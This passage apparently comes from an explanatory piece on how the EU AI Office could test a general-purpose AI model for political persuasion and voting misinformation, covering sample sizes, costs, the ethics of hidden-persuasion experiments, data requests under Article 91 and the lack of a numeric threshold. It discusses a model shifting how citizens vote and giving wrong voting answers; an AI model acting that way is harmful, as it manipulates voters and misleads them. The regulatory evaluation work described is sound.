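| 600 | 2.5 points | −0.5 to 4.5 | Impossible to tell |
| 6,000 | 0.8 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| 24,000 | 0.4 points | 1.6 to 2.4 | Yes |

Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Paying 6,000 people €12 an hour for a half-hour experiment would cost €36,000. The Office would also have to pay the campaigners and researchers, and it would need time to recruit participants in several countries and translate the material.

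The most realistic experiment would be ethically difficult for a public authority. If the Commission used the eight-week American study's method of hidden persuasion with real candidates, it would be secretly trying to change how EU citizens vote. It could use invented candidates or minor policy questions and explain the purpose afterwards, but the results might then overstate the model's influence in a national election.

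To estimate how many people the model reaches, the Office could use Article 91 to ask for usage figures, such as how many EU users discuss elections and how many accounts the company has closed for political spam. For posts that spread elsewhere, officials would need data from social media platforms, which their colleagues can request under the Digital Services Act.

Finally, officials can't determine from an experiment how much persuasion is too much. If they confirmed the results in Calder's report, the company could reply that honest arguments change minds too, that most of the effect fades within months, and that the model stays within the limit in its Framework. The Commission would then have to explain why the results still raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and the Act gives no figure for it to cite.

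A few officials could test a model for unintended misinformation in an afternoon by counting its wrong answers about voting, without recruiting anyone. But to order improvements because of those answers, the Commission would first have to show that false content from the model is a systemic risk.
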